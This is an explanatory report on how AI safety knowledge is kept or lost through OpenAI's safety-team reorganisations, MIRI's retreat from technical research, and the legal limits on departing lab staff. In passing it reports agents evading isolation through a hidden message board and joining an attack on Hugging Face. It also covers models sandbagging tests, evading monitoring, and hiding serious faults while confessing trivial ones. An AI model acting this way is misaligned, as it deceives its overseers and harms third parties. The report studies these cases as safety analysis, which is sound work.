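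Scandinaro led the team for about five months. In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, announced that he was leaving. The chief research officer, Mark Chen, put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who already led alignment research, and Saachi Jain replaced Heidecke as interim head.

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and given its work to senior staff in existing teams. Several outlets repeated the story, and OpenAI then told them, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain.

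The two accounts agree that Scandinaro gave up the top job and that different people lead the work on different risks, but they disagree about whether these people still form a team. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologized for its original story and said it understood that Scandinaro's move was the only change. The Next Web kept its article, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), added the denial, and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. It also admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

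OpenAI knows its own structure better than newspapers do, but it was preparing to go public and had an interest in appearing stable. It gave the same statement to ETV Bharat for *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), so the denials in different outlets count as one piece of evidence. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defending the restructuring as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". He sounds more like he is defending a real change than denying one, although he may have meant the whole July merger.

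Some of the separation may also have happened more than a year earlier. In April 2025 a spokesperson told the same newsletter, by then called Obsolete, that several teams shared the preparedness work. The team's official status matters less for preserving its knowledge than whether the people who test for cyber risks still regularly compare results with those who test for biological risks, and neither account shows whether they do.

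### Should safety staff sit together?

Chen's memo to staff gave OpenAI's reasons for the merger. The company was training and releasing models faster, which had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety", and he wanted safety staff to influence decisions earlier. The Next Web adds that a central team can become a place where people file warnings without acting on them. Safety testers also need information that only the people training a model have, such as what they changed last week, and testers are more likely to get it if they work alongside those people.

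Critics of the merger worry that a safety team inside the research organization has less power to delay a release, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026). They also object that no single team would know how different risks combine.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for deciding which dangerous abilities to test for and what safeguards they require, shows why this could matter. It warns that a model which is good at hacking and can work for long periods without direction might get around the company's monitoring, making every other risk harder to track. Another concern is sandbagging, when a model performs worse on a test than it could. If the cyber testers discovered that a model was sandbagging, the biology testers would have to reconsider any reassuring results of their own. They would probably hear about it quickly if everyone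 worked in a single team, but in separate teams somebody has to realize that the biology testers need to know. Jain, as their common manager, could make that connection, but only if the cyber testers tell her.

Something similar went wrong at OpenAI in 2026. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, a team noticed in May that AI agents supposed to be isolated were using an improvised message board, but didn't understand how significant this was. The agents later crashed the service they were using, and OpenAI erased the messages when it rebuilt the service. In July, about 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software.

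Another group at OpenAI might have recognized the danger if it had heard about the messages in May. But Scandinaro was still head of preparedness then, and Chen had not yet merged safety with research, so the July changes can't explain the failure, which happened despite a dedicated team. The case shows how important it is for information to reach the right people, but it doesn't show whether a dedicated safety team works better than one merged with research.

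### One-year terms

The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff, connects these separate areas. Under the Preparedness Framework, it approves the company's analyses of how each kind of severe harm might happen and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

In April 2025 OpenAI's spokesperson told Obsolete that the group's leadership rotated in one-year terms to balance "continuity of knowledge and expertise" with "fresh and timely perspectives". Changing leaders every year could help preserve knowledge because after three terms, three people would have done the job, and the company would depend less on any one of them. Each change would also require a handover while the previous leader was still available to answer questions.

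The drawback is that each leader must give up the job soon after learning it. This matters most for rare decisions, such as what to do when a model reaches the framework's highest risk level. A leader might serve a full year without facing one, and the next leader would then have nobody to learn from.

Sandhini Agarwal, who led the group in April 2025, had been in the post for two months. If OpenAI kept to its rotation plan, her term ended around February 2026. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that she left the company in July 2026, so a successor would have had about five months to consult her. Without the rotation, OpenAI might have had to replace her with somebody who had never led the group.

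### Losing a contact

Some of a safety team's knowledge is in its relationships with people outside the company. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, examine its internal records. Tomek Korbak says he was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the investigation. OpenAI fired him and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026.

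According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, which was part of his job. OpenAI said in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* that all three researchers had broken rules on handling sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising concerns. Neither side has published enough evidence to settle the dispute.

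Whoever is right, METR lost a contact who knew the investigation from OpenAI's side. OpenAI says many of its researchers already work with outside safety groups and that it is finalizing contracts with external assessors. Those contracts can give the assessors access to records, but a new contact at OpenAI will still have to learn what the assessors have already examined and what they found hard to interpret.

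The three also warned that their dismissal had frightened former colleagues, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). If staff become reluctant to talk to outside researchers, less of their knowledge will exist elsewhere when they leave.

### Could published safety tests reveal a loss?

OpenAI publishes system cards with many of its models, describing how it tested them for dangerous abilities. One way to look for lost knowledge is to compare cards from before and after July 2026. GPT-5.6, which OpenAI launched in the week that Heidecke announced his departure, and the later GPT-6 Astra would be an obvious pair. But each kind of change a reader might find has more than one possible explanation:

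| Difference between the cards | If OpenAI lost no knowledge | If it did |
|---|---|---|
| A test is missing | Every recent model passes it, so it has stopped being useful | The person who maintained it has moved |
| A method has changed | The old method missed something | The new testers didn't know why their predecessors had chosen it |
| Scores change sharply without explanation | The model's abilities changed | The new testers used different settings without realizing it |
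| Nothing has changed | The testers still have their skills | They run old code that they no longer understand |

OpenAI had good reasons to change its methods that summer. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks had failed in ways that existing tests did not catch. The company paused access and built new tests. Astra was also the first model that OpenAI placed at the highest level of cyber risk, so it needed different safeguards from GPT-5.6 whoever was in charge.

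The timing of a change can also mislead about its cause. In April 2025, OpenAI revised the Preparedness Framework and dropped a promise to test versions of its models that had received extra training in risky subjects. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, criticized it for doing so quietly. Candela had given up the Preparedness post only weeks before. The spokesperson said he had been closely involved in preparing the new version, so his leaving the post may not be why the promise was dropped.

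The series of system cards is also incomplete. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one in April 2025, saying it was not a frontier model, and released its Deep Research tool weeks before publishing the safety report on it. Even a complete series would mostly show which tests the company chose to report, leaving out warnings that testers discussed and dismissed and tests they considered but never built.

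The framework itself has a gap that comparing test results would not reveal. It tells OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches the highest risk level until the company has specified adequate safeguards, but doesn't say what those safeguards should be. Not For Private Gain complained that the company was improvising them for Astra. The people who had worked on the framework would have been useful in deciding what to add, even though no knowledge had been forgotten, since the framework had left the safeguards for later. By then Candela had been out of the Preparedness post for more than a year, and Agarwal had just left the company.

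## What became of MIRI's technical knowledge after its change of course?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) kept its name, its leaders and a large reserve of money when it gave up most of its technical research. It could largely choose what to keep because, unlike FHI, it didn't answer to a university faculty and, unlike OpenAI, it had no products to release.

MIRI changed its strategy during 2023 and announced the change in January 2024. In the announcement, its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, said that MIRI would pursue an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. He said that public communication would support that goal, and that both would probably take priority over research.

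MIRI says it began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and its yearly spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022. It had 11 people on its payroll at the end of 2022, according to a forum user called Roko. As at FHI, some of the people who could have explained the old work had probably left well before MIRI officially announced its change of course.

Bourgon gave two main reasons for the change. First, MIRI's staff had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of them more than they expected. Second, politicians and the public had taken warnings about human extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. One staff member disagreed in a footnote to the announcement, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best in the longer term and that its mathematical experience could produce theoretical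 frameworks useful to regulators.

MIRI promised to keep some technical alignment research, and it did. Gretta Duleba, who had by then left her job as MIRI's communications manager, wrote in *Gretta Duleba's Shortform* (2026) that this work had never stopped but was a much smaller part of the whole. In its 2025 fundraiser, MIRI expected to spend $2.3 million on research the following year, but that figure included most of its AI governance work, so it could make the technical research look larger than it was.

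### Public mathematics and private software

MIRI's best-known technical work is agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealized reasoners. Textbook theories of rational choice usually place the reasoner outside the world it thinks about, but a real AI system would be part of that world, much smaller than it, and might be able to rewrite itself. MIRI published its first agenda for studying such reasoners in 2014. One later result, logical induction, is a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

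The second body of knowledge comes from research that MIRI started in 2017, based on ideas from Benya Fallenstein and two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Companies train today's AI models by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's numbers to reduce its errors, and the resulting models are hard to interpret. MIRI wanted a different foundation for AI that would be transparent from the start. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) explains that the staff built software to test their intuitions, much of it in the programming language Haskell, and would not release the technical details "anytime soon".

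The same update introduced a policy of "nondisclosed-by-default" research, under which most results stayed inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them. The policy also covered work outside the new programme. *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) said that most of MIRI's other research was private too, and that its public work was "unrepresentative" of the whole.

| | Agent foundations | Programme begun in 2017 |
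|---|---|---|
| Published | The 2014 agenda, logical induction, several decision theories and a long introduction, *Embedded Agency* | The general aims |
| Summarized | Some later results, in blog posts and funding requests | The working methods, and a short verdict in 2020 |
| Missing from MIRI's public updates | Results that former members say they never wrote up | What the software did, which experiments failed and how |

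In December 2020, Soares wrote that the private programme had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Some of its staff were leaving MIRI, while others were trying to rescue the research or had begun different experiments. MIRI continued to support the research on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022.

In late 2025 a MIRI employee described an ambitious project with many staff that had produced "(essentially) nothing". The employee dated the project to 2020 and 2021, so it could be the last phase of the 2017 programme or a separate attempt.

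### The agent foundations team leaves

MIRI's *June 2024 Newsletter* (14 June 2024) announced that the agent foundations team, including the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had come to doubt that such work could produce significant results in time. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a new focus, or keeping it as an independent group that used MIRI's legal status and raised its own money. The newsletter doesn't explain why they rejected these options.

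Abram Demski had worked full-time on the team since 2017. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), he wrote that discussions about the team's future had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and that applying for grants and jobs took more of it afterwards.

He described his finances in *Understanding Trust*, a funding request he wrote for Manifund in late 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given him $10,000 in advance but turned down his main application, and small donors were sending about $2,000 a month. A private donor then offered roughly $100,000, but it took him about six months, and legal fees, to work out how to receive it. By January 2026 he had secured funding for both 2025 and 2026.

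Demski had asked for $144,000 a year, including health insurance. That was less than 1% of the $16 million MIRI expected to have in reserve at the end of 2024. MIRI's leaders thought they had better uses for the money. As with FHI, which had an unspent grant, a lack of money can't explain why the work lost its institutional support.

Another line of theory, infra-Bayesianism, already had support outside MIRI. This is Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's framework for reasoning when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis the reasoner can consider, and MIRI had singled it out in 2020. By mid-2024, ALTER (2024), an Israeli organization, was reporting continued work on it, including projects by trainees at MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers.

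### The tiling problem after MIRI

The tiling problem, Demski's main subject, is the clearest example of what happened to a single line of research. The problem concerns whether an AI system that could rewrite its own code would keep, for example, a rule against deceiving its operators. A property "tiles" if an agent with that property will preserve it whenever the agent modifies itself or designs a successor. If a safety rule doesn't tile, developers have to make sure the system never gets the chance to remove it.

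If an agent builds a successor smarter than itself, it can hardly predict everything the successor will do, so it can't check each action in advance. It needs another reason to trust the successor, much as a person can trust a chess program to win without knowing its next move.

When Demski wrote his funding request, he described two partial answers:

- Updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a plan for every situation in advance, has a simple tiling result. But it applies only if the agent knows exactly what its successor would do in each situation.
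- Sam Eisenstat, a former colleague, had proved a limited result using logical induction, which suits the problem because it deals with uncertainty that more thinking could remove.

He believed he was close to combining the two approaches. He also wrote that many results remained unpublished and that everyone else he knew of had stopped working on the problem. He put the work's truck factor, the smallest number of people whose departure would stall a project, at one.

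One of the missing results may be Soares's. In 2018 he reported that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the tiling problem, and promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually." Demski's overview of the subject six years later doesn't mention it. Perhaps later work had made it unimportant, or Demski wasn't free to discuss it. An outsider can't tell whether it is worth looking for.

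The research continued, and more people now understand it. Demski taught it to four students in the spring of 2025 through AI Safety Camp, a programme for newcomers to the field. Two of them became co-authors of *Understanding Trust*, a paper he had drafted for the 2024 ILIAD conference. He published a second paper, *Communication & Trust*, for the 2025 conference. *Understanding Trust* treats self-modification as a special kind of action whose effects are certain. *Communication & Trust* more realistically allows any action to carry some risk of disrupting the agent's own reasoning, though Demski calls the advance "incremental".

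He had also recorded his lectures for the students, but he disliked listening to himself and found the editing hard. MIRI could easily have paid someone else to do it. Only two videos were online when he wrote his *Understanding Trust Project Update* in January 2026, with more on the way.

Demski's approach has also changed. The January update doesn't report the combined theory that had seemed close in late 2024. MATS's *Abram Demski*, a 2026 profile for prospective students, describes a different version of the problem, in which the agents update their beliefs as they learn. One logical inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress, another represents AI progress, and the student studies when the first should trust the second. The profile lists AFFINE as his employer. A later MATS profile adds a more speculative project, in which the student would guess what practical advice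 the theory would eventually give and test that advice on current AI systems.

Much of Demski's hope now rests on work by Eisenstat. An agent and its successor may divide the world into different concepts, so a rule stated in one's terms may have no clear meaning in the other's. In 2024 Demski called his own ideas about this "murky and speculative". Eisenstat has since written a theory of how concepts form, which Demski reviewed in *Condensation* (2025). Condensation sorts information into separate pieces, so that a few of them are enough to answer a typical question. Ordinary compression mixes the information together, so a reader may have to unpack all of it to answer one question.

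Demski's follow-up, *Condensation and Relevance*, came out of conversations with Eisenstat, so at least these two still develop ideas together without a shared employer. The theory has also attracted other readers. *A Summary of Condensation*, written by someone else, explains it and compares it with related research.

### Was the abandoned work worth keeping?

MIRI's leaders said that agent foundations was too slow, not that it had failed, and Demski agrees that slow progress is its biggest problem. The MIRI employee who described the 2020–2021 project thought it had been the right bet even though it produced almost nothing, and called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time". These judgments weaken the argument that MIRI lost little because it gave up methods that had failed.

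Slow research also becomes more useful if MIRI's new strategy works. After MIRI posted its June newsletter on the forum LessWrong, a reader pointed out that the benefit of pausing AI development is the extra time, and asked why MIRI would not sponsor research during that time. Soares and Yudkowsky have a partial answer. They think people should first find ways to enhance human intelligence, then leave alignment to the smarter people who result. The reader had anticipated this answer and argued that those people would presumably want as much earlier work as possible.

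The reply is stronger for the private programme, which MIRI itself judged a failure. Knowing why a method failed can save others from trying it, but in 2020 Soares didn't know why this one had. He thought the cause might be MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Another team could reasonably try again if MIRI had carried out a good idea badly, but not if the theory was wrong. A new team can't tell from the published verdict which explanation is right, and MIRI may not have known either. The code and notes might help someone work it out, especially with the original researchers' help.

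Secrecy may have been part of the problem. In 2018 MIRI expected its secrecy policy to speed up research, because staff had reported thinking more freely in closed meetings, where they didn't have to worry that an idea might help someone build dangerous AI. Demski later thought that secret work went significantly slower because it lacked feedback from outsiders. He was describing his experience at MIRI in general, not the 2017 programme, and neither he nor MIRI had a controlled comparison.

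A full account would probably spare few people from repeating the work, since most of the field now studies models trained by gradient descent. The employee who wrote in 2025 about the failed project also tried to draw general lessons from MIRI's record, such as that a project needs an owner with a clear vision and that smaller projects succeed more often. The employee then apologized that this felt "sort of useless". A researcher choosing between two designs would instead need to know what went wrong with a particular one.

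In 2018, MIRI argued that its unfinished ideas were not worth the effort of explaining. It compared them to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell reduced their contents to a few equations. But by MIRI's own account, Maxwell found those equations by reading Faraday's work. If a research programme ends before anyone has distilled its ideas, later researchers have only its notes to work from.

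MIRI also feared that its ideas might help others build more powerful AI, and even a method that failed to make AI safe could do that. This is a reason not to publish everything, but it doesn't rule out a private handover. In 2018 MIRI said its policy left open the option of sharing findings with selected safety groups. It also acknowledged that delaying the release of a result would leave others less time to build on it. By December 2020, some of the people who could have explained the private programme were already leaving.

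## What can departing lab staff take with them?

Former members of MIRI's private programme probably know more about why it failed than MIRI has published. Researchers who leave AI companies also often know more about their work than the company has published, but contracts and the law limit what they may tell a new employer or the public. They also lose access to the company's models and computers.

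### Four legal limits

A company can restrict its former staff in four main ways:

| Restriction | What it prevents | What it usually leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement | Telling outsiders anything the company has defined as confidential, which may be much more than its trade secrets | Public information and a person's general skills |
| Trade-secret law | Taking, revealing or using information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect | Anything public, or that others work out for themselves |
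| Non-disparagement agreement | Criticizing the former employer, even on the basis of public facts | Discussion that isn't critical |
| Non-compete clause | Working for a competitor for a set period | Work in other fields |

Non-compete clauses are the biggest obstacle to departing staff using their general skills elsewhere. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, voids most of them. English courts may enforce one if it goes no further than is reasonable to protect the employer's legitimate interests. A researcher in London may have to wait months before joining a rival, while one in San Francisco could start the following week. By the time the London researcher can start, the AI models she knows best may be out of date.

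### Skill or secret?

Even in California, a court can keep a researcher out of a job if there is evidence that he took files. In August 2025 xAI sued former engineer Xuechen Li, alleging that he had admitted stealing trade secrets to take to OpenAI. On 2 September, Judge Rita Lin signed the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), which imposed temporary restrictions. Li had to give up control of his personal devices and accounts for up to 14 days so that examiners could find and delete xAI's files.

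The court order barred Li from working on generative AI for OpenAI or any other competitor, or discussing the subject with their employees, until xAI confirmed the deletion. It was due to expire after five weeks unless the court extended it, but while it lasted it restricted him more than many non-compete clauses would.

xAI then sued OpenAI itself and lost. Lin dismissed the case in February 2026, noting that xAI had pointed to eight employees who moved at around the same time but to no misconduct by OpenAI. She dismissed an amended version for good in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), she held that asking a new hire about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. Otherwise, she reasoned, employers could be liable whenever they asked candidates what they had done before. The lawyer Sarah Tishler summed up the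 principle as "hiring from a competitor is not the same as stealing trade secrets from one", in a comment that Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit* reproduces.

The ruling protects the hiring company more than the departing employee. In her February decision, Lin wrote that xAI might have valid claims against "a couple of its former employees", as heise online's *No plausible claim* reported. A candidate can break the law by answering a routine interview question in too much detail.

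A researcher may take her skill at noticing when a model is exploiting its scoring rule, because she could apply it to any model. She may not take a private set of prompts that exposes the problem in her old employer's model, and memorizing the prompts instead of copying them does not necessarily give her the right to use them. Tacit knowledge, which is the hardest kind to put into a handover document, is therefore the easiest to take legally.

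A company may struggle to prove that a former employee used its secrets. In its case against OpenAI, xAI would have had to show under federal law that OpenAI received and used the alleged secrets. The case ended before the court considered how anyone could prove such use, a problem discussed in Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. Unlike a copied file, a remembered result that influences a colleague's choice of experiment may leave no evidence.

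Ordinary working habits can become a legal risk, as a recent lawsuit shows. In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees over hardware secrets. According to Mondaq's *Apple, OpenAI, And High-Tech Poaching*, Apple alleged that one had asked job candidates to bring Apple parts to their interviews, and that the other had kept his work laptop and used it to download files. OpenAI and both men deny the claims.

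OpenAI countersued Apple in November, saying that 400 people had joined it from Apple. It accused Apple of encouraging staff to work on personal devices and accounts, then preventing them from separating work files from private ones when they left (The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets*). Apple denies the counterclaims. The case concerns consumer devices, but a safety researcher with work notes in a personal cloud account could face the same problem.

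Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* cites lawyers who say AI companies increasingly use trade secret suits against competitors and former employees. A researcher who can't afford a long case may stay silent about things she is legally free to discuss.

### OpenAI's exit contracts

In 2024, departing OpenAI staff faced a restriction on criticizing the company, separate from any limits on sharing technical secrets. Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who later counted the departures from AGI safety, refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement when he left that April. He risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity, the stake in the company he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

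The news site Vox revealed the terms in May. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* describes a lifetime ban on criticizing OpenAI. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* quotes the contract, in which employees agreed to keep its terms secret "now and forever".

The contract also had non-competition and non-solicitation clauses. California's rule probably made the non-competition clause unenforceable against most of OpenAI's staff, but someone leaving without a lawyer might not have known that. A non-solicitation clause can restrict departing staff from recruiting former colleagues, which could make it harder for a dispersed team to work together again.

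Some of the wording was hard to interpret. The post first read a clause against "interference" as banning anything that might harm OpenAI's business. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that it only prohibited stealing business relationships, and the post accepted that he might be right.

After Vox published its report, Sam Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He apologized for the provision that allowed the company to do so, and said he had not known about the provision. Vox then reported that his signature was on documents giving the company broad power over employees' equity, though a signature doesn't prove he had read them closely.

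OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their equity or enforce the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms. *OpenAI fallout*, a LessWrong discussion, notes that the promised release covered "one-directional" agreements, in which only the employee promised not to criticize. One contributor doubted that every former employee had received the letter, and pointed out that anyone still under the contract could not say so. The lack of complaints was therefore weak evidence that OpenAI had released everyone.

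The reversal allowed people to criticize OpenAI but not to describe its unpublished research. A former member of the Superalignment team could say the company had given safety too little computing power, but would still have needed permission to publish the design of an experiment the team never ran.

### Protection for people who report a danger

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, complained in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because they protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks the employees feared were not yet illegal.

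The letter asked companies to accept four principles:

- They would not use agreements that forbid criticism about risks.
- They would set up an anonymous way to report concerns.
- They would let staff raise concerns with regulators and the public.
- They would not punish staff who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter, according to SiliconANGLE's *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks* (2024). But the letter was a request, so it gave nobody legal protection.

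California went further with SB 53, a law on frontier AI (the most powerful models) that took effect in January 2026. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law protects any employee who reports a violation of it, such as a large developer's false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, or a failure to report a serious incident within 15 days. The law also protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents when they report a danger that breaks no law.

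The second kind of report must concern a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would seem not to qualify, and neither would a cyberattack that a person told the model to carry out.

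The law doesn't cover contractors, although companies often hire them to test models. The fine for retaliation is $10,000, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million, though an employee can also sue for damages. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) blames late amendments for narrowing the group the law protects. However, large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and give their directors quarterly summaries of what staff report. If they do this properly, warnings from people who later leave will at least be on record.

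Congress has not passed an equivalent law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with support from both parties. It would cover former employees and contractors as well as current staff, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, a shortcut that a single senator can block, but the bill was still pending in November.

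Competing federal proposals could also change California's rules. Anthropic has drafted a bill that would protect whistleblowers but override some state AI laws, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would replace state frontier safety laws with federal ones (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections, but that their plans for AI are still unclear.

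| Protection | Status | Who it covers | What they may disclose | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to warn letter | Voluntary | Current and former staff | Concerns about risk, with confidential details as a last resort | The company, regulators or the public |
| SB 53, violations | In force | Any employee | Breaches of the law, including false safety claims | Government agencies, or managers and colleagues able to deal with them |
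| SB 53, dangers | In force | Staff responsible for serious risks | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | California's attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and responsible colleagues |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Pending | Current and former staff, and contractors | Security weaknesses, violations of federal law, and failures to respond to specific dangers | Federal authorities, including Congress |

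None of these would protect someone who gave another laboratory a useful training method. Lawmakers designed them to get warnings to people who can act on a danger, so they don't cover most research knowledge.

### Knowledge that needs a laboratory

Even without legal restrictions, much of what a researcher knows might be useless in her new job. Her knowledge of one unreleased model may not apply to another company's models, and her old employer may replace that model within a year.

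Training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises and receives a score, cause a similar problem because each has its own faults. Someone who spent months learning how models cheat in one company's coding environment will know what kinds of cheating to look for elsewhere, but will have to find the next environment's faults herself.

A departing researcher will also lose access to the training logs. She may remember that a model's behaviour changed halfway through a run, but she can't check whether the change began before or after somebody adjusted the scoring rule, so she may draw the wrong lesson from it.

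A departing researcher may lack the computing power to repeat her work elsewhere. California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A processor doing a thousand trillion calculations a second would need more than 3,000 years to do that many, and 10,000 of them would need about four months. A university group could study smaller models, but it couldn't check a result that appears only in the largest ones.

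Leike and Kirchner avoided most of these problems when they returned to weak-to-strong training at Anthropic, because they used open models and public data. They also had a large company's resources. A researcher who moves to a small non-profit may be legally free to continue her work but unable to afford it.

### A method that failed

Suppose a researcher at a large Californian AI company tests a way of training models to report their own rule-breaking. The method works on small models, but the company's largest unreleased model learns to confess trivial faults while hiding serious ones. The company abandons the method, and she leaves for another lab. She has signed a normal confidentiality agreement but has not promised to avoid criticizing the company. Her exact position would depend on the details of her contract.

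A researcher who saw a method fail in her former employer's unreleased model needs permission to publish the result. Even the model's existence may be confidential, and a failed experiment can be a trade secret if knowing about it would save a competitor money. She can use published research to argue that the method could fail in larger models. Her new laboratory could also test the method on an open model and publish the results, provided she doesn't use her old employer's code or notes. But if the failure appears only in very capable models, readers of that paper might wrongly conclude that the method is safe.

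A former employee who describes a confidential experiment to a friend at another company breaks her confidentiality agreement just as she would by publishing it, though her old employer is less likely to find out. She may still tell the friend that she thought her old employer took too many risks. It is safest to explain the experiment itself before leaving, to colleagues who are staying.

A researcher who joins a new laboratory may use her general skill at designing tests there. But a colleague may propose a method that she knows failed at her old company. If she says so, she reveals the result, but if she says nothing, the team may waste months on it. She could recommend an early test on the largest available model, which is sensible advice for almost any safety method. Her old employer would find it hard to prove that she had used a secret, but she still might not have been entitled to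 use it.

The failure alone probably gives her nothing to report to a regulator. If the company publicly claimed that the method kept the unreleased model's catastrophic risks under control, she could report a false statement to California's attorney general. She might also be able to report a danger if the company planned to rely on the method and she had good reason to expect a disaster large enough for SB 53 to cover. She would be more clearly protected if she reported before resigning, because the protections are written for employees. Either way, the researchers most likely to repeat the experiment would not learn about the failure.

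### The laboratories' case for secrecy

Her former employer could have good reasons to keep the result private. A full account would show how a model can hide serious faults from a test meant to reveal them, which could help someone evade another company's safeguards. Details of how a tester got a model to help with a weapon carry a similar risk.

A further reason is security, since each additional person who knows how a company trains and protects its models is another target for criminals or foreign governments that want to steal them. Grassley's bill reflects this danger, as it would let staff report security weaknesses, including lapses that could allow foreign entities to acquire AI technology.

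Legal protection can also make a company more willing to share knowledge internally. If anyone could take results to a competitor, managers might tell each team only what it needed to know. Staff would then understand less of one another's work, so a single departure could do more damage.

These arguments are strongest for model weights, attack methods and detailed descriptions of weak safeguards, and weaker when staff would reveal only the fact that a safety method failed. Companies may also want to hide embarrassing results. Kokotajlo told Goldman that there was a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was fit to publish. He was a critic who had already left, and OpenAI replied only that it was proud of its safety record and welcomed debate.

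In the hypothetical case, the company could publish one sentence warning that the method had failed on a larger model, without naming that model or explaining how the model hid its faults. Other laboratories would then know to test the method carefully before relying on it. An attacker would learn something too, but much less than from the full experiment.

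## What do former lab staff reveal in public?

The researcher in the hypothetical case couldn't publish her failed experiment, but she could still write publicly about her former employer. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of text, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Fortune (2026) reported that the post had over 150 million views within two days. Few research papers reach so many people, but readers of such a post don't necessarily learn much of what the laboratory knew.

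### Four kinds of content

Suppose a former tester writes about checking whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Her article could contain four kinds of content:

- technical methods and results, such as how the test works and what the model scored
- facts about how decisions were made, such as that managers released the model before the testers had finished
- forecasts and judgments, such as her view that the next model will be dangerous
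- appeals for change, such as a proposal that companies wait for test results before each release

Another team can reuse a method directly. Outsiders can use facts about decisions to see where a company's safeguards failed and what to ask next. A judgment may draw on years of tacit knowledge, but readers get only the conclusion.

### Nine former employees

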